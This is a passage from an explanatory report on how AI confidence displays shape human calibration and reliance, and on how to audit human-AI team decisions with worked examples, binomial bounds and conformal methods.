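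In a second experiment, the researchers varied the certainty and length of the explanations. The responses began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one, or only the answer. Readers were less confident in answers that sounded less certain. Longer explanations also raised their confidence, but did not help them recognise errors. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

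Judging confidence by the length of an explanation is particularly risky with language models because they can easily generate extra text. If a doctor receives two diagnoses, one explained in a sentence and the other in four paragraphs, the second will tend to seem more reliable even if the model was no more confident in it.

Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence narrowed both gaps. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect by keeping only the ratings where the wording matched the internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a low-probability answer. In those ratings, readers' estimates had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than with the models' ordinary explanations. This was a reanalysis, and no group of participants used a model whose wording always matched its confidence. The method should still work in a real system, since it needs only two cut-offs to divide internal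 confidence into low, medium and high.

### Confidence that drifts towards the AI's

An AI's confidence can also change how sure people are of their own answers. In *As Confidence Aligns*, 270 Americans predicted whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered 40 questions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80.4%, so it was well calibrated. The participants were right 64% of the time without its help.

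While people worked with the AI, their average confidence in their own answers moved closer to 80%. Some of this shift remained after the AI was gone. Feedback on each answer weakened the shift, and the part that remained afterward was no longer statistically clear. It made no detectable difference whether participants made the final decision themselves, had a rule pick the more confident answer, or only watched the AI decide.

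Drifting towards the AI's confidence made most people's calibration worse. During the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards it widened the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. For example, someone who is right 64% of the time and drifts from 72% to 78% confidence goes from 8 points of overconfidence to 14. Another 25 people were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so drifting towards it improved their calibration. The other 44 were underconfident, and a small upward drift helped them too.

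Confidence also became a poorer guide to who was good at the task. In the first stage, more accurate people were slightly more confident, with a correlation of 0.17. The correlation fell to 0.06 with the AI and 0.03 afterwards, neither distinguishable from zero.

This weakens any rule that compares the person's confidence with the AI's. If both report about 80%, the comparison can't show that one is right 64% of the time and the other 80%. When a rule picked the more confident answer, teams whose human member was worse calibrated tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.43). The link was weaker when the person made the final decision (−0.22). These correlations are consistent with drift lowering accuracy, but they don't prove it.

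Recording one's own answer first does not fully prevent the problem. These participants did so on every question, but seeing the AI's confidence on earlier questions had already moved their own confidence toward it. This is another reason for a decision rule to use a person's past accuracy instead of how sure she feels.

The experiment had no comparison group that used a less confident AI or no AI, so practice could explain part of the shift. A later experiment that varied how confident the AI appeared provides stronger evidence.

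### A good decision now or a better judge later

If people absorb an AI's level of confidence, a cautious AI might make overconfident people better calibrated. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* reports a test of this in November 2026, using the white blood cell images described in the first section. The 300 novices first judged 100 images with the right answer after each one, then 100 with an AI's prediction after each one, and finally a new set with neither. Everyone saw predictions from the same network, which was 94% accurate, in one of three forms:

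- The original probabilities were too cautious for such an accurate network, because it had learned from human probability judgements.
- The recalibrated probabilities were much more extreme. Over 80% of them were at most 10% or at least 90%.
- The categorical predictions named the type of cell without any probability.

The table uses the calibration error from Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score.

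| Display | Display's own error | People's error before the AI | People's error afterwards | Gain in people's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, cautious | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.041 | 3.8 points |
| Recalibrated | 0.005 | 0.062 | Little changed | 3.0 points |
| Categorical | None | 0.067 | Little changed | 2.6 points |

Only the cautious display improved people's calibration, although it was the worse calibrated of the two displays that showed probabilities. People who saw it were still overconfident, but less than before. When they stated 90%, the true chance was about 77%, up from about 65% at the start. These figures ignore any general tilt towards one answer.

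Participants had learned to be more cautious in general, not to recognise which cells were difficult. Gains in accuracy and discrimination did not differ detectably between the three groups. The researchers also fitted a correction to each person's judgements to remove any uniform increase in caution. The corrected judgements were only slightly more informative after the AI phase, and the groups that had seen probabilities gained no more than the group that had not.

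A recalibrated display probably fails to teach calibration because a very accurate AI must report probabilities close to 0% or 100%. A novice who is right about 70% of the time would be overconfident if they copied that level of certainty. A perfect AI would report only 0% and 100%, which amounts to telling the novice the right answers. Earlier research found that such feedback doesn't improve calibration.

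The best display of AI confidence for teaching may be the wrong one for making decisions. Suppose doctors start treatment when the chance of disease is above 90%. If the true chance is 97% but a cautious display shows 80%, they will wrongly withhold treatment. During training, the same 80% may help a novice learn to be less certain. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that overstating the AI's confidence helped people make decisions with the AI present, but they did not measure how well people judged without it afterwards.

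The lasting value of the cautious display is uncertain. The test took place in the same session, on one task, with novices recruited online. Experts may be less overconfident and so have less to gain, and an underconfident person might get worse. The paper concludes that any teaching display should be openly disclosed, with the calibrated probability still available. That seems right, since a trainee who later makes real decisions needs to know whether the screen is showing the calibrated probability or the cautious number used for teaching.

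### Choosing a display

The evidence supports some choices better than others.

- **Show the corrected probability for live decisions.** The city experiment is the most direct evidence, because it changed the AI's average confidence while keeping its accuracy fixed. It used a low-stakes task, so the benefit in medicine or finance could be larger or smaller.
- **Show how often the AI has been right at that level.** A display might say "80%: right in 80 of 100 similar cases". None of these experiments tested such a display, but it gives people directly what Li and Steyvers' participants had to learn over 50 trials.
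- **Use numbers, and define any words that go with them.** *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) cites research finding that words feel more natural but numbers are more precise and less ambiguous. Fregosi and colleagues chose labels because people interpret percentages differently, and earlier studies had treated 75% as "high" or as "medium". A display can combine the two, for example "80% (likely)", with the range for each word listed nearby.
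- **Keep explanations short and tie them to evidence that the person can check.** In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation made people more confident, but accuracy was 48.8%. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a better result in a question-answering task, where explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. Confidence was not a strong predictor of whether people switched.
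- **Show outcomes as they arrive.** Feedback helped people correct the AI's figure in the dot experiment and reduced confidence drift in the income experiment. It is less useful when outcomes are slow, or when the AI errs so rarely that people see few mistakes.
- **Judge a display by people's decisions rather than their opinions of it.** In the logic-puzzle experiment, people gave highly confident advice an average usefulness of 2.48 out of 4 and hesitant advice 1.87. Whether the label suited the answer made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). Ratings of trust did not reveal miscalibration in the city experiment without the warning, or in the rain and loan experiments.
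- **Use deliberately cautious probabilities only for training, and say so.** The white blood cell experiment supports this for overconfident novices. Before adopting it, a team should check the trainees' own records, because the same display could make an underconfident trainee worse.

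## Testing whether the joint judgement can be trusted

Human–AI teams usually beat the person working alone, but on average they do worse than the better of the person and the model. A team should therefore compare its joint judgements with those of each member alone before relying on them. It also has to check the cases where the person and the model agree separately from those where they disagree, because calibration can be good overall but seriously wrong in one of these groups.

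### How teams compare with their best member

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each difference in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. Human-AI teams beat people working alone by 0.64 on this scale, but trailed the better of the person and the AI by 0.23.

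The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Teams beat both members by 0.46 when the person was better, and trailed the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One experiment shows both patterns. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In over 95% of the systems they reviewed, the person made the final decision, so the less accurate of the two often decided.

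Human-AI teams did worse than their best member on tasks with a fixed set of options (−0.27). On tasks that involved creating content, the estimated effect was positive (0.19) but not clearly different from zero. Displaying the AI's confidence made no detectable difference, although this analysis did not assess whether that confidence was accurate.

In October 2026 the same researchers released an automated update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), in which AI agents found and read experiments on generative AI, producing 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than their better member alone (by 0.35, or 0.20 without the outlying experiments). The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some entries may be wrong, but the overall pattern is credible because it is similar to the 2024 result. The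 comparison with the better member uses only 54 of the 451 experiments, because the rest did not measure the AI alone.

These averages may understate how well teams do when they learn how their decisions turned out. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on the right answers, and only 10 papers included any feedback. Teams with feedback beat their better member by 0.12, while teams without it fell short by 0.17. This difference is uncertain, and no study had varied feedback experimentally. The difference was larger when the AI also gave explanations (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without).

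### The audit procedure

Results varied so much between experiments that no average can tell a team how well it is doing. An audit of its own cases can. It takes seven steps:

1. **Choose cases like those to come.** Take every case from a set period, or a random sample. Leave out any case that the team used to correct a confidence or to choose its decision rule.
2. **Record the person's first answer and confidence** before she sees the model's.
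3. **Record the model's answer and corrected confidence**, along with the model version, prompt and settings.
4. **Record the final answer and its confidence**, and what the team's rule would have recommended.
5. **Establish the truth.** Whoever does this should not know any of the three answers.
6. **Score the person alone, the model alone and the joint judgement** on the same cases.
7. **Repeat the scoring within cells**, meaning groups of cases such as agreements and disagreements. Choose the cells before looking at the results.

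The team needs to record the person's first answer before she sees the model's, because nobody can reconstruct it afterwards. Without it, the team can't tell whether she improved on the model's answer or would have done as well alone. The audit should also start after people have had some practice with the system, since early mistakes may not last.

### A worked audit

Suppose a hospital audits 400 patients who may have a pulmonary embolism, and a scan later shows whether each patient has one. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the team reports 85% confidence in every final answer. When the doctor and the model agree, their answer is the final one.

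| Cases | Number | Final answer right | Accuracy | 95% interval | Joint confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreements | 300 | 285 | 95% | 92% to 97% | 85% |
| Disagreements | 100 | 55 | 55% | 45% to 64% | 85% |
| All | 400 | 340 | 85% | 81% to 88% | 85% |

Confidence and accuracy are both 85% overall, so the ECE is 0 and the reliability diagram has a single point on the diagonal. But the team is 10 points underconfident when its members agree and 30 points overconfident when they disagree. Computing the ECE with agreement and disagreement as the two bins gives 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.15.

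The 55% comes from only 100 cases, so it is uncertain by about 10 points either way. That range excludes 85% but includes 50%, so we can't tell whether the final answers in disagreements are better than a coin toss.

The easiest improvement is to report 95% confidence for agreements and 55% for disagreements. The answers stay the same, but the Brier score falls from 0.1275 to 0.0975 and AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.79. The ward can also see which patients need a second look.

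The audit also has to compare the team with each member alone. The question has only two answers, so whenever the doctor and the model disagreed, one of them was right. Suppose the model was right in 60 disagreements and the doctor in 40. Then the doctor alone was right on 325 patients (81%), the model alone on 345 (86%) and the team on 340 (85%). The team beat the doctor but not the model, which is the usual pattern.

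These differences are uncertain. The final answer differed from the model's in the 55 cases where the doctor kept her own answer. She was right in 25 of them and the model in 30, so the team trailed the model by five cases, or 1.25 percentage points. The margin of error is about 3.6 points, so the hospital can't tell whether the team or the model is better. The evidence that the team beat the doctor is stronger, because its lead was 3.75 points with a margin of error of about 3.3.

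If final answers differ from the model's this often, a team needs about 440 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gain over the model, and about 2,700 for a two-point gain. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 952 test questions, too few to reliably detect the gain it measured. GPT-5-mini alone was right on 68.9%, and a rule that chose between its answer and the majority answer of several people was right on 69.3%, a difference of about four questions. The researchers estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain that small, barely higher than the roughly 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gain.

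### Which cells to check

Agreement and disagreement come first because the team can always tell which it is facing. Accuracy can differ between them even in successful teams. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, where people had more than one AI adviser, the advisers agreed in 55% of 682 cases, and the final answers in those cases were always right. In the largest group of disagreements, 90.9% of final answers were right.

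| Cell | Problem it can reveal | Cases needed in the cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreements | Errors that both judges share | About 75 for a margin of 5 points, or 290 for 2.5 points, if accuracy is near 95% |
| Disagreements | A poor choice between the two answers | About 95 for a margin of 10 points, or 380 for 5 points, if accuracy is near 55% |
| Disagreements within one kind of reasoning | A rule that works for some questions and not others | About 95 for each kind, for a margin of 10 points |
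| High confidence on both sides | Confident errors that nobody would think to review | 59 without an error to put the error rate below 5%, or 299 to put it below 1% |

Testing each kind of reasoning separately is the hardest requirement to meet. If a quarter of cases are disagreements, getting 95 disagreements for each kind takes about 380 cases of that kind. If the hospital's 100 disagreements were split evenly among four kinds, each kind would have only 25, and the margin of error would be about 18 points. A sample that small can reveal a serious failure but can't confirm that the joint judgement is reliable. A team with too few cases can pool several doctors' records or divide the reasoning into fewer kinds.

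Cases where the person and the model are both highly confident should be checked separately, because the two may share a misconception. When a doctor and a model are each 90% sure of the same answer to a yes-or-no question, that answer should be right 98.8% of the time, provided that yes and no were equally likely beforehand and the two make errors independently. If the shared answer were right in only 92% of a few hundred such cases, that would show that they share errors or that at least one of them is overconfident when 90% sure.

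Grouping cases by the person's own confidence also helps, because an audit that groups them only by the model's confidence would miss the loss of the person's calibration that Nalisnick and colleagues found in combined probabilities. But the number of cells should stay small, since with 20 cells and 95% intervals, about one will look wrong by chance.

### Finding the cause of a bad result

When a team does badly on disagreements, the signal may be uninformative, the weighing rule may be poor, or people may not be following the rule. Replaying the disagreements from the audit record under different rules can separate these causes.

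Suppose the model's corrected confidence was higher than the doctor's in 50 of the hospital's 100 disagreements, and the model was right in 45 of those. The doctor's was higher in the other 50, and she was right in 35. Following the more confident judge would have given 80 right answers. Under the hospital's more cautious written rule, the doctor was to follow the model only if its confidence was at least ten points above hers, which was true in 40 cases. The model was right in 36 of these. The doctor was right in 36 of the remaining 60, so the rule would have given 72 right answers.

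| How to settle the 100 disagreements | Right answers | Accuracy on all 400 cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always follow the doctor | 40 | 81.25% |
| What the doctor actually did | 55 | 85% |
| Always follow the model | 60 | 86.25% |
| Follow the written rule exactly | 72 | 89.25% |
| Follow the more confident judge | 80 | 91.25% |

The signal is informative, because using it well gives 20 more right answers than always following the model. The written rule is a little too cautious and loses eight right answers. The doctor's departures from the rule lose another 17, so the hospital should first find out why she makes them. She may not understand the rule or may distrust the model. She may also have private information that the rule ignores, but then her departures should have improved the results.

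An uninformative signal would look different. If the best rule had given only 61 or 62 right answers, neither a better rule nor more discipline could have helped much, and the team would need another confidence measure. Xu and colleagues found this on questions about detecting deception, where every measure of the AI's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.5. Their team also had little to gain. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of all the questions, so even perfect choices would have reached about 78%. (The participants were members of the public, and experts might have caught more errors.)

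### Measuring reliance

Researchers often say that people rely on an AI appropriately if they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. This standard judges people by hindsight. A doctor who follows a model that is right 90% of the time in such cases has decided well, even if this happens to be one of the other 10%. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose measures that avoid this problem. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, and use four scores:

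- The **baseline** is the score of the better member alone. In the audit, this is the model's 60 right answers in disagreements.
- The **benchmark** is the score of the best possible choices between the two answers, given the available information. Here it is 80.
- The **actual score** is what the person achieved, which is 55.
- The **constrained benchmark** is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the person did.

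The doctor followed the model in 45 of the 100 disagreements, so her reliance level is 45%. The best way to follow it 45 times is to choose all 45 from the cases where the model was more confident. On average, that gives 40.5 right answers from those cases, 0.5 from the other five in that group and 35 from the cases where the doctor was more confident, for a total of 76. Guo and colleagues then split the loss in two:

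reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline) = (80 − 76) / 20 = 0.20

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline) = (76 − 55) / 20 = 1.05

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. The two losses add up to 1.25, and a total above 1 means the team did worse than its better member.

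The doctor's main problem is therefore when she relied on the model, and telling her to trust it more would not address that. Her reliance level was only five points below the ideal of 50%. A simple count of errors could mislead the hospital into thinking the main problem was too little trust, because she rejected the model's right answer 30 times and accepted its wrong answer 15 times.

Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that the AI's explanations hadn't helped because they made people rely on it too much. People did rely on it slightly too much, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from choosing the wrong questions on which to accept its advice.

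In a second experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the benchmark was barely above the baseline because the AI was much better than the participants. No display or training could have made the human-AI teams much better than the AI alone. Researchers who calculate the benchmark first can avoid running a trial that has no chance of success.

The benchmark is easy to overstate. If the information is so detailed that every case is unique, the best rule in hindsight gets every disagreement right. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a cautious version of the benchmark, which sorts the information into a few broad groups and tests the resulting rule on cases not used to make it. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeatedly draw random samples of cases from the record and recalculate all the scores for each sample.

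### When the team can act without further review

A team may want to act at once on its safest answers and send the rest to a second reviewer. It first has to decide how many errors it can accept. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, gives a simple rule based on costs, which is to act without review if

chance of error ≤ cost of a review / cost of an error.

If a review costs $100 and a wrong decision costs $2,000, the limit is 5%, assuming the reviewer is always right. If reviewers are wrong in 2% of such cases, review removes less of the risk and the limit rises to 7%.

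The next step is to choose a threshold, such as "both judges agree and each is at least 90% confident", and count the errors among past cases that meet it. An exact binomial bound turns this count into an upper limit on the true error rate. With k errors in n cases, the 95% upper bound is the error rate u at which the chance of k or fewer errors is exactly 5%:

Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × uⁱ × (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

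where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from n. With no errors, this simplifies to u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. No errors in 300 cases therefore puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. The table shows how many cases a team needs for three common limits.

| Errors found | Cases needed for a 5% limit | For a 2% limit | For a 1% limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
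| 0 | 59 | 149 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 236 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 313 | 628 |

Suppose the AI and the human both met the 90% confidence threshold in 120 of the hospital's 300 agreements, and one of those shared answers was wrong. The upper bound on the error rate is 3.9%, so the hospital could skip the second review for such cases if it accepts a 5% error rate, but not if its limit is 2%. Agreement alone would not meet even the 5% limit, because with 15 errors in 300 agreements, the true rate could be nearly 8%.

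The bound is valid only if the team chose the threshold before looking at these cases. Someone who tries 20 thresholds and keeps the one with the fewest errors will probably find one that was merely lucky. A team can avoid this by choosing the threshold on half of its cases and calculating the bound on the other half.

### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction starts from a target error rate and works out how many answers to keep open in each case. For a 10% error rate, the basic version takes four steps:

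1. For each of n past cases, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the team gave to the true answer. A high score means that the truth came as a surprise.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 past cases, this is the 90th.
3. For a new case, keep every answer whose own score is no higher than that cut-off.
4. If only one answer remains, act on it. Otherwise, send the case to a reviewer.

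Suppose the cut-off is 0.80, so that every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20% stays on the list. If a patient's probabilities are 60% for pneumonia, 25% for an embolism and 15% for heart failure, the list keeps the first two diagnoses and the case goes to a reviewer. Lists made this way will contain the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time, however badly calibrated the probabilities are, as long as new cases resemble the past ones closely enough that their order doesn't matter.

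This 90% guarantee is an average over all cases, including the ones sent for review, so the error rate can be much higher on the cases the team decides alone. Suppose the team answers 100 yes-or-no questions and sends 60 to review because it can't rule out either answer. Those 60 count as correct, since keeping both answers always includes the true one. The team could then be wrong on 10 of the other 40 and still meet the guarantee, even though that is a quarter of the cases it decided alone.

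Saka's August 2026 study shows this happening with real data. A program had to predict, from the facts of 1,000 European Court of Human Rights cases, whether the court found a violation. Saka compared a standard conformal rule with a stricter one that put an exact binomial bound on the error rate for each predicted outcome. Both had a target accuracy of 95%.

| Rule | Decided without review | Accuracy on those cases | Would-be errors sent to review |
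| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard conformal | 29.1% | 85.9% | 72.1% |
| With binomial bounds | 14.0% | 96.8% | 96.3% |

The standard rule let through errors in about 4% of all cases, within its 5% allowance, but 14% of the decisions it made without review were wrong. Always predicting a violation would have been right in 89.8% of cases. The standard rule was also hardly better than chance at finding errors, since sending a random 71% of cases to review would catch about 71% of the errors. The stricter rule did much better than the 86% expected by chance.

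The bounds failed when the program predicted the rarer outcome, no violation. The error rate exceeded the limit in 46% of random splits of the data because each split had too few such cases. For the study's smaller samples, Saka states that finding no errors in 25 cases still allows an error rate of up to 7%, but the exact 95% bound is 11%. The language models scored only 200 cases, so the results for 1,000 cases appear to depend on a simple program that counts words. No human reviewers took part, so the study measured how many errors would reach a reviewer but not how many the reviewer would correct.

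*Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) tested a more ambitious method, CARE, which learns from each human decision and corrects the model on similar cases. It also recalculates its threshold as the model changes. In tests on driving collisions, hate speech, robot safety and workplace hazards, CARE needed 25% to 81% fewer human decisions than the methods it was compared with. On videos of workplace hazards, with a 5% limit on errors, it sent 21.7% of cases to a person, compared with 57.1% for a fixed conformal threshold.

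CARE's guarantee is also an average over all cases, and it treats every case sent to a person as correct. If 21.7% of cases go to a person and 5% of all final answers are wrong, 6.4% of the model's own decisions are wrong. The tests used the datasets' reference labels in place of human reviewers, so real reviewers' mistakes would add to the overall error rate. A team that needs to limit errors on disagreements, or on one kind of reasoning, has to calculate a separate threshold from cases of that kind.

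### When the truth arrives late or never

If outcomes take months, a team should group cases by the date of the decision and score each group only when nearly all its cases have outcomes. The earliest outcomes are often unrepresentative. For example, patients with a missed embolism may return within days, while the hospital confirms the others' recovery only at a check-up three months later. An audit after two weeks would make the team look much worse than it is.

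If checking every case costs too much, the team can check all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, as long as it weights the results. Suppose the hospital scans all 100 patients in the disagreement group, where 55 final answers are right, and 60 of the 300 in the agreement group, where 57 are right. The raw accuracy is 112 out of 160, or 70%. Each scanned agreement represents five in its group, so the correct estimate is (55 + 5 × 57) / 400 = 85%. The sample has to be random, because if doctors scan only the agreements that worry them, the estimate will be too low.

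Some decisions make it impossible to observe whether they were right, as with the rejected loan applications mentioned earlier. The bank can approve a small random share of the applications it would narrowly have rejected and see who repays. Similarly, a medical team can order the confirming test for a random share of the patients it would have sent home.

If no outcome will ever exist, the team can use a stand-in such as the majority view of specialists, but the stand-in's errors limit what the team can learn from the audit. If the specialists are wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions and the team is wrong on a different 5%, the team will seem right about 90% of the time instead of 95%. With specialists who make that many errors, the audit couldn't confirm that the team's error rate is below 1%, however many cases it included.

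Even without a stand-in for the correct answer, disagreements between the two judges limit how accurate they can be. On a yes-or-no question, one judge must be wrong whenever they disagree. If they disagree on 25% of cases, their error rates add up to at least 25%, so their average accuracy is at most 87.5%. It could be much lower, because they may both be wrong when they agree.

Berger and colleagues note that late or missing outcomes also make learning harder. A team in this position should therefore rely less on people working out when to trust the model and more on a written rule, which it can test on older cases with known outcomes.

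### When to retest

Any change that requires refitting the model's confidence also requires a new audit. Changes on the human side, such as new staff, a new display or a new decision rule, require one too. Experience can also make a new audit necessary, because people may learn when to trust the model or let their confidence drift towards its level. A bound meant to apply after a change should not rely on results from before it.

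CARE is designed to keep its threshold valid while its model learns, but Zhang and colleagues assume that the cases keep coming from the same source. If a hospital opens a trauma unit, its old cases no longer represent the new ones, and neither CARE nor an ordinary threshold can guarantee the error rate.

To catch unannounced changes, a team should keep reviewing a random sample of the cases decided without full review. Suppose the threshold is meant to keep errors at or below 1%, and the team checks 100 such cases each quarter. If the true rate is still 1%, the team has only about a 2% chance of finding four or more errors, so four errors are a good reason to restore full review and repeat the audit. If the rate has risen to 5%, the team has about a 74% chance of catching the increase in the first quarter and a 93% chance by the end of the second.
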